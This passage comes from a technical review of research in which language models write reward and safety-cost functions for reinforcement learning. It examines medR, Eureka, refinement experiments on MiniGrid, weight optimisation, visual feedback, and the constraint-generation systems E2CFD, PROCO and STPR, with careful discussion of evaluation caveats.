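Their own system, medR, asks a model to select the most important measurements, such as blood pressure and lactate, and clinicians check the selection. The model then writes 20 reward functions. Each rewards changes in a potential, here an estimate of the patient's health, and subtracts a charge for heavier treatment. To choose among the 20, medR applies each function to the hospital records and calculates three correlations:

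- **Survival:** does the total reward rise with a score based on whether the patient lived and how steady their organ function was?
- **Confidence:** does the total reward fall when the patient's measurements are out of date?
- **Competence:** does the total reward rise when the patient's condition improves with little treatment?

For comparison, GPT-5 wrote a reward function in one pass from only a task description and a list of the available measurements. This method, called one-shot generation, uses the first valid function the model writes. In sepsis, GPT-5's function scored higher than the medR function on survival (0.73 versus 0.68) but lower on competence (0.50 versus 0.69).

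These numbers are correlations, not survival rates, and they don't measure how a trained policy performs. The 0.50 shows that GPT-5's function was worse at distinguishing efficient from wasteful treatment in the records. Xu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that an agent would pursue survival through inefficient or unsafe treatment, which is plausible, but the correlation alone doesn't show it. The comparison also favours medR, whose function was chosen as the best of 20 using these same three measures, while GPT-5 wrote only one.

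The survival measure is also flawed. Part of the published formula counts how often a patient's organ-failure score stays within 2 points of its starting level, so a patient who improves by more than 2 points loses credit, just like one who deteriorates by that much.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies on each reward and estimated their value from the records. The method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. Every policy needs the same yardstick for this, and they used a reward that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had written. Higher (less negative) is better:

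| Reward used for training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' actual decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Human: survival or death only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Human: step-by-step changes in health | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Human: both combined | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| GPT-5, single pass | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| Qwen3-Max, single pass | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
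| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

In sepsis, GPT-5's reward function did far worse than a simple human-written rule based on changes in the organ-failure score. The medR function did only slightly better than that rule, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. In dialysis, the ranges for all the trained policies overlap. Ventilation is the only task where medR clearly did better than all the human-written rewards.

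Every trained policy also scores far higher than the doctors. This doesn't show that the policies would treat patients better, because no patient received the recommended treatment and a language model wrote the measure used for scoring. If language models write medical rewards in similar ways, that measure would favour policies trained on generated rewards.

The policies differ less on a second measure, which is how often they chose the same treatment as the doctors for sepsis patients who survived. The rate was 27.7 percent for the medR policy, 27.6 percent for the one using GPT-5's reward, and 27.5 percent for the one using the human step-by-step rule.

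Research on digital health programmes, which try to change people's habits, allows a firmer comparison because it can use data on how people actually behaved. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared ways of estimating a reward function before such data exist. In one study, an estimate based on behaviour simulated by Llama-3.3-70B was more accurate than one based on people's guesses, but less accurate than one based on a sample of the real data. Across the studies, the best models did about as well as people. Here the model supplied examples of behaviour rather than writing the reward as code.

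### How good were the human rewards?

Beating a human-written reward means little if that reward is bad, and many are. *Eureka* cites a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said the results were not the best possible. When Eureka's search started from a human reward instead of from scratch, the result beat that reward on every task tested, even when the human reward was poor. *Eureka* suggests that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

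Some baselines are even weaker. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, lists several "expert-designed" rewards for comparison. One gives −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so a car that stays parked and is never hit gets the maximum reward. Another balances collisions, speed, lane position and smooth steering. Beating this second reward would be much better evidence of skill at reward design.

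Several studies also share the same results for human-written rewards. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) took its human results from *Eureka*, so it does not independently test how well people write rewards.

Generated rewards seem to have less of an advantage over human rewards when the human ones are stronger. In the racing and satellite studies, where experts had worked on the human rewards, the generated ones performed about as well. Two studies are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that *Eureka*'s 52 percent gain is partly due to weaker human rewards in its comparison. *MAPL* (2026), a study of legged robots, concludes that methods based on generated rewards still need repeated revision and substantial manual tuning on complex tasks.

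### Could the models have seen the answers?

The human-written rewards for popular benchmarks are public code, so a model may have read them in training, and a good result could partly reflect memory. *Eureka* argued that this was unlikely for GPT-4, because the model's training data ended in September 2021 and both benchmarks used in the paper came out around that time or later.

On the Isaac tasks, most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. A few correlated negatively and still did better than the human rewards, which is hard to explain if the model was copying them. Another test used a new task, spinning a pen in a simulated hand. The model wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and an agent that trained on this first and then practised the spin could keep the pen turning for many cycles. This shows that the method can work on a new task,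 but not that it beats a person there, because there was no human reward for comparison.

The argument from dates does not apply to later models, and researchers have kept using the same benchmarks. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) reached state-of-the-art results on Bi-DexHands with one-twentieth of the reward samples used by the previous best method. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) used all 20 Bi-DexHands tasks, and *RF-Agent* (2026) and Liu and colleagues each used 17 tasks from Bi-DexHands and Isaac Gym. By then, a model's training data could have included *Eureka*'s published rewards as well as the human ones.

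The model in LEARN-Opt may also have relied on what it memorized in training, even though its input was only text. Cardenoso and Caarls adapted their robot descriptions from the public documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used software library, so the model's training data probably included information about these robots.

*Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) shows how much recall can matter in a related task. Models had to find the best point of a mathematical function by trying values, and some of the functions were well-known test problems. After a model recognised one of these by name, the gap between its guesses and the best possible value tended to shrink by several orders of magnitude. When the researchers disguised the same functions by transforming their inputs and outputs, the gap shrank more slowly after the model named the function.

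Researchers could test rewards the same way, by renaming a benchmark's variables or changing the robot's proportions or the goal, then checking whether the model's reward still outperforms the human one. The main results from *Eureka*, CARD and LEARN-Opt come from standard versions of the tasks, so they cannot show whether the model's success comes from memory of those tasks or from skill at writing rewards.

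Familiarity does not guarantee a good reward, however. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) prints failed rewards that Claude wrote for the ant and the humanoid, two of the most familiar robots in the field. The humanoid's reward for running is

3.5 × tanh(speed) × upright × heading

where tanh levels off as speed rises. It also pays up to 1.0 for being upright, 0.8 for facing the right way and 0.5 for standing at the right height, and takes away 8 if the robot falls and ends the episode early.

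Suppose each posture term runs from 0 to 1. A robot that stands perfectly still earns 2.3 points per step. One that stumbles forward at a speed of 0.5, with "upright" and "heading" both at 0.5 and its height correct, earns about 0.4 for running and 1.8 in total, before any penalties. Early in training, standing still therefore earns more than trying to walk. A successful humanoid reward in the same study had a separate term for forward speed, so even a clumsy step forward earned some reward.

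## Which errors show up in training, and can the model repair them?

Training would reveal the flaw in the humanoid reward that scores standing still above stumbling forward, because the total reward would climb while the speed stayed near zero. A language model given both figures might identify the problem and rewrite the function. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of repair and reported large gains, but their control experiments suggest that a better first prompt could have produced much of the improvement.

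### The test

Nine of their 13 environments come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent turns, steps forward, picks things up and opens doors. The other four come from the physics simulator MuJoCo: two robot arms that reach for a target, and two simple robots that run or hop. Most of the grid tasks pay nothing until the end. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The official description, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives the final reward for success as

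1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed)

and 0 for failure.

Wang and colleagues compared five conditions, nearly always with ten random seeds each:

- **No shaping:** the agent gets only the environment's own reward.
- **One-shot generation:** Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a shaping function, and the agent trains on it.
- **Refinement:** Haiku revises its function up to three times, each time after a short trial run.
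- **Hand-written:** a person designs the bonuses.
- **Random network distillation:** the agent gets a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which requires no knowledge of the task.

On the grid tasks, each trial run lasted 500 episodes and the final training run lasted 3,000. After each trial, Haiku received its old code, the success rate, the average reward and any warnings from a few simple rules. One rule triggers a warning when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 percent, which may mean the agent is collecting bonuses without finishing the task. Another triggers a warning when both values are below 0.1, which may mean the bonuses are too small.

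### Flooding, misread interfaces and weak bonuses

The most damaging errors included reward flooding, where small rewards paid at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. On DoorKey-8×8, which has an eight-by-eight grid, one of Haiku's functions paid 0.02 for every step forward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of forward steps is worth

0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

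Reaching the goal pays at most 1, and it ends the episode, which stops the bonuses. About 70 forward steps are already worth more than the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles, and it succeeded in about 5 percent of episodes. (Turning earns nothing, so a circling agent collects somewhat less than 2.0. If a third of its actions are turns, the total is about 1.3, which still beats the goal.)

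The invented cup function has the same flaw, since it rewards the robot at every step for holding the cup. The usual fix is to give each bonus only once. In this study the functions could store information between steps, so a function could record that it had already given the bonus for the key. One-time bonuses still lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends unless the designer can justify something else.

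Haiku's functions also contained errors about the simulator's interface. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. Some functions got these numbers wrong, and a function that treats 0 as "go forward" rewards the agent for spinning on the spot. Other functions tried to read information that the interface did not list.

These errors depended on the prompt. The basic prompt only summarised the interface. For a later experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote a complete description of it, including all seven actions, the meaning of every number in the agent's view and every field the function could rely on. With that prompt, none of the functions from three models used an unlisted field or an invalid action number, but the automatic check would probably miss a valid number used for the wrong purpose.

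But more information did not always help. MiniGrid's wrapper also supplied short event descriptions, such as a message that the agent had opened a door. Removing these messages made almost no difference on DoorKey-8×8, but on KeyCorridor, a task with a locked door along a corridor, it raised success from 55.2 to 86.8 percent over five seeds. The messages seem to have led Haiku to write overly specific rules, while the functions it wrote without them relied more on the agent's position and what it was carrying.

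The third type of error, shaping that is too weak, was rare. It is also hard to identify, because an agent that never finds the goal looks much the same whether the bonuses were too small or training failed for another reason. Wang and colleagues found all three types by reading the generated functions, so their classification shows which errors recur but not how often to expect them.

### What refinement achieved

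The table gives success rates in percent over the last 100 training episodes.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

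On the three remaining grid tasks, every condition stayed below 8 percent. Random network distillation did not beat training without shaping on any of the nine tasks, although it later solved DoorKey-5×5 with a smaller bonus.

Refinement helped most on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where an unaided agent rarely reaches the goal and the route divides into clear steps. On LavaGap, where the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava, both the one-shot and refined rewards did worse than no shaping. The refined version's shortfall is within the spread between seeds, but the one-shot functions clearly did harm. The agent could already reach this goal often enough to learn from the plain reward, so extra bonuses could help little and could distract it.

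Haiku's first reward function for DoorKey-8×8, which was later repaired, reasonably gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. At a discount of 0.99, holding the key forever is worth up to 1.0, as much as the best possible finish. With this function, the agent succeeded in 29 percent of trial episodes.

Haiku then removed the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid, and success rose to 67 percent. In the next version, it raised the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 and added more rewards for exploring, and success rose to 78 percent. The last version dropped the exploration bonuses and penalized the agent if it failed to move for 60 steps. Success reached 99 percent, but the training run was six times as long as the trials, so the code does not account for all of the last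 increase.

### Is the function to blame, or the training?

Rewriting a function only helps if the function is the problem. Two runs on the same task can differ because Haiku wrote different code or because training itself involves chance. In principle, the variation in performance J splits into two parts:

Var(J) = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f])

The first part is how much the average result differs between reward functions f, and the second is how much results differ between training runs on the same function.

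Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated functions, using the same five random seeds for each, to estimate how much of the variation came from the function and how much from the seed. This made 25 runs per task. On DoorKey-8×8, the function accounted for 96 percent of the variation, with a 95 percent interval from 66 to 100. In a separate test, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points when they retrained one function with ten seeds, and 47.5 points when they trained ten functions with one seed. Retraining with a different seed therefore does not fix a bad function on this task.

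Results for other tasks were less clear. The reward function accounted for 50 percent of the variation on KeyCorridor, 19 percent for a reaching arm and 7 percent for the hopping robot. The uncertainty intervals for these estimates all start at zero and end between 63 and 90 percent, so there is little basis for ranking the tasks. The estimates do suggest that a better function would help less with the hopping robot, where longer training made a large difference.

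### How much of the gain comes from feedback?

The refined condition had two advantages besides the revisions. Its agents could train for up to 4,500 episodes in total rather than 3,000, and its prompt, unlike the one-shot prompt, listed common mistakes to avoid.

Training time explains little of the gap on DoorKey-8×8, where one-shot functions reached 57.9 percent with 4,500 training episodes, about the same as before. On KeyCorridor they rose from 31.2 to 54.8 percent, so longer training could account for a good part of the gap there.

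The list of mistakes mattered more. It told Haiku to avoid bonuses at every step, to check the action numbers and not to make bonuses too small, and it was the same in every round. Wang and colleagues tested what happened when they withheld parts of the feedback:

| What Haiku received after a trial run | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
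| The same figures, plus the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same figures and list, plus warnings triggered by the run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Figures alone were not enough for a good repair. On KeyCorridor, Haiku did no better with them than with a single attempt. Adding the fixed list raised success there by a statistically clear 59 points. The further gains from run-specific warnings, 10 and 16 points, are too uncertain to count as established. On DoorKey-8×8, much of the gain comes from a single seed, which had 1 percent success without the warnings and 100 percent with them.

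The list does not depend on a training run, so a user could put it in the first prompt. Wang and colleagues did this in their strictest comparison, and also included the complete interface description. Each refined run started from the same function as its one-shot partner and used the same training seed. They also added two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | Task | One-shot with full prompt | Refined |
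|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for the greater chance of a false positive when making several comparisons. For Haiku, the better prompt alone raised one-shot success on DoorKey-8×8 from 58.3 to 79.2 percent, closing about half the gap to the original refined result. On KeyCorridor, the refined result fell from the headline 86.7 percent to 46.5 percent, which shows that results on that task are unstable.

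Refinement may well help a strong model with an occasional bad function, but ten seeds are too few to show it. Opus 5's gain on KeyCorridor came from four seeds that improved, while the other six tied. The test calculates how often chance would give all the differences the same sign. With only four differences, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴, or 0.125, and the correction multiplies this by six, giving 0.75. The test therefore could not have found a significant effect here, however large the four improvements were.

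A simpler alternative to diagnosis is to write several functions and keep the best. With the basic prompt, the best of three reached 92.3 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1 percent on KeyCorridor, compared with 97.6 and 86.7 percent for refinement, though neither difference is statistically significant. Another method wrote two candidates, revised the better one twice using only its scores, and kept the best of the four. With the full prompt and the same number of episodes as refinement, it reached 98.4 and 61.7 percent, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 percent for refinement with warnings. Neither of these differences is significant either, so the test provides no evidence that the warnings work better than selection combined with revision based on scores.

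### False alarms

A false warning can lead the model to make a good reward function worse. The flooding rule compares reward with success, but the running and hopping tasks have no success condition. The program recorded their success rate as zero while their average reward was around 2,000, so every trial run triggered the warning. Haiku responded by removing bonuses that had been helping.

For the hopping robot, refinement with these false alarms ended at an average return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained on the environment's default reward for the same total of 1,600 episodes. Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return falls or stalls during a trial. The false alarms stopped, but the hopping robot still reached only 472, with a final training run of 1,000 episodes. The running robot did about as well as with one-shot generation.

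The flooding rule may also raise false alarms on grid tasks. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but has not yet found the goal, can earn more than 0.5 while making real progress. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 percent, an improvement they attribute to fewer false alarms.

That experiment used only three seeds, though, and chance can produce large differences with so few. Success on KeyCorridor fell from 71 to 18 percent when a different rule, which looks for stalled learning, was removed. That rule needs more than 1,000 trial episodes before it can give a warning, and the trials had 500, so removing it could not have changed anything and the 53-point drop was chance. Chance could also explain why KeyCorridor success was 100 percent with trials of 800 episodes but 40 percent with trials of 500.

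### Wrong signs and wrong weights

A task with several goals gives a model more ways to go wrong, because it can write sensible reward terms and still balance them badly. In *Large Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024, not the group behind *Text2Reward*) asked GPT-4o for a reward for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors. The vehicles had to avoid collisions and borders, reach the sensors in time and save energy.

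GPT-4o's first attempts contained wrong signs, miscalculated distances and terms that gave a reward too rarely to learn from. The researchers had the model write one term per requirement and tested each term separately. When a term failed, they used a second prompt, the "reward critic", to have the model list possible causes, check them against the simulator's code and correct the term. One round of correction was enough for every requirement.

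They also planted an error by reversing the collision penalty, so that vehicles earned points for coming too close to each other. The critic found the error, but a method modelled on *Eureka*'s, which received the whole function and its training results, changed only the weights, even when the prompt stated that the code contained errors. The training results could mislead because frequent collisions look like a sign that the collision penalty is too small. But raising the weight on a reversed penalty rewards the vehicles even more for colliding.

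Wrong weights were easier to repair. When the researchers made the energy penalty 100 times too heavy, GPT-4o needed 3.66 rounds on average to find weights that met the requirements, trying five sets of weights per round. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 5.33. Without the method's short written summary of the training log, GPT-4o needed 4.66 rounds. *ERFSL*, a later version of the work by Xie, Xu and colleagues, made the penalty 500 times too heavy, and GPT-4o recovered in 5.2 rounds and GPT-4o mini in 8.6. The whole-function method took small, random steps and tended to raise other weights instead of lowering the one that was wrong.

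These results come from one task, with three to five repetitions and errors the researchers chose. Newer models still seem to have trouble with weights. Liu and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, report that weights set by the model alone were inconsistent from round to round. Their system combines the weight the model proposes for each term with a measure of how closely that term tracked the agent's performance during training. When they let the model set the weights alone, average performance on three tasks fell to 63.9 percent of the full system's. Most of the drop came from a block-stacking task, where success fell from 31 to 4 percent. On the task with a four-legged "ant", performance was 94 percent of the full system's.

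### Giving the weights to an optimiser

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (URDP) has DeepSeek-V3 write the reward terms but sets their weights with Bayesian optimisation, which Mo's system also uses. URDP avoids some training runs by comparing the candidate functions first. It drops functions that duplicate each other and spends more of the search on functions with unusual terms.

On 35 robot tasks, URDP reached its best rewards with 52.4 percent of the training runs that *Eureka*'s method needed. With equal numbers of runs, it also found better rewards:

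| Benchmark | Human | *Eureka*'s method | URDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym (human-normalised score) | 1.00 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| Two-handed tasks (success rate) | 45.9% | 46.6% | 67.5% |
| ManiSkill2, object handling (success rate) | 43.4% | 44.9% | 79.2% |

The URDP researchers also looked at why revision sometimes made rewards worse. They report that *Eureka*'s method lost performance during the search on 23 percent of Isaac tasks. In three quarters of these cases, the model had changed only the weights, and on one task it kept switching between the same few values without making progress. For URDP the figure was 1 percent. (There are only nine Isaac tasks, so these percentages must count something smaller than tasks, such as repeated runs.)

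One experiment tested the optimiser's contribution by keeping the two-stage design but having the language model set the weights. Results were worse with the same number of training runs, which supports letting the model decide what to reward and an optimiser decide how much. However, tuning weights can't add a missing term, and it requires a fitness score to judge each setting.

URDP's results also suggest that unusual terms can be useful. Terms that appeared in few of the model's drafts were often ones that human designers had not used, and removing them from a reward for a robot hand made the trained policy worse, so a term that few drafts include is worth testing before it is deleted.

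### Showing the model what happened

Numbers alone may not be enough to identify the cause of a failure, so Lee and colleagues built a Reward Design Agent (RDA) that also uses images. RDA uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write reward functions for them. After each training run, GPT-5 examines images of the trained robot, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. It then revises both the subtasks and the code.

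In one search, a humanoid that was supposed to push a box with both hands leaned on it with its chest instead. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and noted that the hands were barely touching the box. In the revised function, it multiplied the reward for moving the box by a measure of contact from whichever hand had weaker contact. If either hand lets go, that measure is zero, and the robot gets no reward for moving the box. A heavier weight on hand contact would still have let the robot make up the lost points by pushing faster.

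Lee and colleagues measured success with each benchmark's own test and used GPT-4.1 to rate, from videos, how well the robot followed the instruction. They gave *Eureka*'s method the same model and computing budget as RDA. On 12 tabletop tasks, the two methods were close. RDA scored 0.95 for following instructions and 0.90 for success, while *Eureka*'s method scored 0.87 on both. On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for *Eureka*'s method, but its success rate of 0.42 was slightly lower.

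Most of the improvement came from the visual analysis. In a test on two tasks, adding it raised the instruction-following score from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83. Also splitting the task into subtasks raised the success rate to 1.0 but barely changed the instruction-following score. GPT-5 guided the repairs and another OpenAI model graded the results, so the two may miss the same faults.

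RDA also had a failure that more feedback did not fix. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it, since a robot that holds on to the ball keeps that reward. Lee and colleagues suggest including the current subtask in the policy's observations, which would involve more than changing the reward.

### Do these repairs hold up elsewhere?

URDP and RDA both outperformed *Eureka*'s method on most measures in their own researchers' tests, but those tests used different tasks, models and training procedures. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods more fairly, running them, including *Eureka*'s, CARD and RDA, in shared software on up to 21 robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained far fewer.

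REvolve, which develops several groups of candidates side by side instead of revising a single winner, was the strongest method overall. None of the others was consistently better than the rest. RDA was less reliable on the humanoid tasks and on Assistax, a set of tasks where a robot helps a patient, such as by scratching an itch. The researchers suspect this is because video does not show enough. For example, a camera can show whether a robot has pressed a button but not how hard it is pressing on someone's arm.

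They also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- summarising the feedback before the model reads it
- using task success as the fitness score
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt
- judging each reward by the version of the policy that scored highest on it during training.

Giving the model statistics for each reward term, as *Eureka* does, was not among them.

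In the same comparison, the model mainly adjusted weights in later rounds of refinement, a task for which URDP uses an optimiser. To test whether revisions brought rewards closer to the benchmark's human-written ones, the researchers used a distance that ignores potential-based shaping and is zero when two reward functions favour the same policies. On ten robot-arm tasks, random functions averaged 0.65, while generated rewards started at about 0.2 to 0.3 and moved slightly further away over five rounds. Closeness to the benchmark's reward did not predict better performance, and revisions can improve the trained policy without bringing the reward closer.

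Finally, the researchers compared spending 16 attempts on one large batch with spreading them over several rounds, with feedback between rounds. *Eureka* had found that revision beats a larger first batch. With Opus 5 writing the rewards, the choice made no clear difference on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and moving an object to a target), the single batch did worst. Feedback helped on tasks that the first batch had not already solved.

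## How does a language model write safety constraints?

All the repairs to reward functions started from a training run that went wrong. Errors in a cost function show up in training less often, because the function has to be right in rare states that training may never reach, such as a child running into the kitchen where the robot is working. If a hazard occurs in one episode in 10,000, a training run of 3,000 episodes has a 74 percent chance of never including it.

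Learning also hides needless prohibitions, because an agent avoids states whose cost is set too high and nobody finds out that the cost was a mistake. Rewards that are set too high are easier to notice because the agent seeks out those states, which is how the boat-racing agent exposed the flaw in its reward.

### E2CFD: from a safety requirement to a penalty

When Wang, Ma and colleagues built E2CFD in July 2024, they knew of no earlier system that used a language model to design cost functions for safe reinforcement learning. They treat the job like reward design, as a search for the cost function whose trained policy gets the highest fitness score. For a task with a cost budget d, they suggest this score:

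F(π) = J_R(π) if J_C(π) ≤ d, and −n otherwise

Here n is a very large number, so any policy within the budget ranks above any policy over it. The cost J_C must come from a trusted measure of harm. If it came from the generated function, a function that assigned zero cost to everything would make every policy appear to meet the budget.

The system works in rounds:

1. **Input.** The prompt contains the task, the safety requirement and how strict it is, and the original reward and cost code, which shows the model the variable names and style.
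2. **Candidates.** The model writes several cost functions. People add a few rough ones of their own, because an imperfect cost function takes little effort.
3. **Syntax test.** The system discards code that does not compile.
4. **Manual review.** A person rejects functions that clearly contradict the safety requirement.
5. **Short training run.** An agent trains briefly with each remaining candidate, and the system measures how it does.
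6. **Weighted sum.** The model scores the candidates, and the system adds them together in proportion to their scores.
7. **Next round.** An agent trains on the combined function. The best combination so far goes into the next prompt.

Wang, Ma and colleagues added the manual review because incomplete prompts often led the model to overlook requirements. A reviewer can easily spot a line that rewards the robot for entering a hazard, but a forgotten hazard is harder to notice because there is no line to check.

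The weighted sum can also weaken a correct constraint. Suppose three candidate functions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last one penalizes a hazard, by 10 points. The combined function penalizes it by 2 points, which may be too little to keep the agent away.

E2CFD then adds the cost to the reward as a penalty, so that any standard training algorithm can use it. This removes the separate budget for violations, so the penalty works like the fixed fine in the self-driving car example, and the agent still gains from a violation that brings enough reward. An operator who wants half as many violations has to find a new penalty by trial and error instead of halving the budget.

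The researchers tested E2CFD on one navigation task from Safety Gym, where a simulated robot drives to a goal past stationary hazards. With a cost budget of 10, its agent had a much lower cost than those trained with five constrained algorithms. That comparison favors E2CFD, since constrained algorithms are designed only to keep cost within the budget. With a budget of zero, only one algorithm had a better spread of costs across episodes, and it did very poorly at reaching the goal.

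E2CFD also uses the language model to write the fitness score. The researchers compared two of these scores, and two points at which to stop training and evaluate a candidate:

| Agent | Episodes that reached the goal | Hazard exposures per 100 episodes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety penalty | 100% | 22.0 | 1.00 |
| Score A, late evaluation | 100% | 0.0 | 1.60 |
| Score A, early evaluation | 100% | 2.3 | 1.08 |
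| Score B, late evaluation | 86.7% | 1.3 | 1.79 |
| Score B, early evaluation | 100% | 3.9 | 1.11 |

Every version was much safer than the agent without a penalty. Early evaluation saved a lot of time but allowed a few more exposures. The experiments used three random seeds and kept the hazards in the same places, so they did not test how the functions would work in an unfamiliar layout.

### "A little more conservative"

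*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder problem, in which the agent learns only from recorded data that contains almost no violations. Such data is common in dangerous work, because a supervisor stops the robot before it crashes. The last recorded state then looks safe, although the robot would have hit an obstacle a moment later.

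The PROCO system makes up for the missing violations with a written description of the danger. A language model turns the description into a cost function. A separate model, trained on the records to predict how the robot moves, simulates what could happen after each recorded state. If the simulation reaches a state that the cost function flags, the agent learns that the recorded state was dangerous too.

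Xue and colleagues simulate only one step ahead because errors in the simulation build up with every step. One step is too short to reach many collisions, so they want a cautious cost function that also flags states some distance before a collision. A single step is more likely to reach one of those states.

The prompt describes the danger and the sensor readings and requests a Python function that returns 0 for a safe observation and 1 for an unsafe one. It also tells the model to be "a little more conservative" and says that states close to a violation can count as unsafe.

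In one task, a robot pushes a box, and coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard is unsafe. For an object d metres away, the sensor returns

r = (3 − d) / 3

The first function that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote flagged hazard readings of 0.90 or more. A reading of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of exactly 0.3 metres. Despite the instruction to add a margin, o4-mini added one only around the pillars that the robot must not touch, and not around hazards.

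That function flagged 2 percent of the safe records. Xue and colleagues wanted 10 to 30 percent, so the system sent this target back to the model. The next version changed the hazard limit to 0.6 metres and flagged 40 percent, and the one after that set the final limit of 0.45 metres. Because "conservative" does not specify how much caution to add, the researchers' target range determined the amount.

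PROCO also tests each function on 100 recorded violations, all of which the function should flag. For a walking robot with a speed limit of 2.3415, a function with a 5 percent safety margin flagged 98 and one with a 10 percent margin flagged 99, so the model widened the margin to 15 percent. The written rule was correct, but the sensor gave only the speed at the end of each step, and the robot could exceed the limit between those readings.

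Xue and colleagues combined PROCO with three existing algorithms for learning from records and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. On the reward scale, 0 is the lowest total in the records and 1 is the highest.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Reward, alone | Reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
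| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Safety improves a lot, but reward also falls sharply. In a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, the reward with FISOR fell from 0.47 to −0.03, so the agent became safe but achieved almost nothing.

The request for caution accounted for less than half of that loss. When Xue and colleagues removed it from the prompt, the average reward with FISOR rose from 0.14 to 0.17. The average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.51, where anything up to 1 counts as safe, and the number of safe tasks fell from 15 to 10. Removing the phrase that told the model it was an expert programmer made little difference.

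The averages don't show that the extra caution had no benefit for a running robot. Its cost was zero with or without the request, but its reward was 0.81 without the request and 0.48 with it.

The request also did little unless the system checked the model's function against data. When the system used the first function unchecked, the average cost was 1.45, about as high as without the request. The cost fell to 0.90 with up to five rounds of feedback and to 0.60 with up to ten, while the reward hardly changed.

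### Constraints as shapes

Some constraints are easier to express as a region of space. In *Don't Do That!*, Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025) had language models write Python functions that take a point's three coordinates and return True if the point is forbidden. Their system, STPR, samples points from the forbidden region and treats them as obstacles. A conventional route planner then finds a way around them, with no learning agent involved.

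The tests covered four instructions in a simulated house: stay out of a security camera's view, avoid a hidden hole, keep out of the kitchen if an animal is there, and keep a safe distance from a fireplace. For the fireplace, the prompt gave its position, its heat intensity, how quickly the heat fades and the highest safe intensity. Llama 3.1 70B, the main model tested, turned these numbers into a formula for a dome-shaped danger zone.

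With these functions, the planner gave the right answer in all ten runs of every scenario. In the camera and kitchen scenarios, the right answer was that no permitted route existed. When the researchers asked GPT-4o or o3-mini to draw the route on an annotated map, both models always avoided the hole, but in each of the other scenarios they succeeded in at most one run in ten.

Across different models, the functions for a scenario either always worked or never did, so repeated attempts would add little. A Llama model with only 1 billion parameters failed on all four scenarios.

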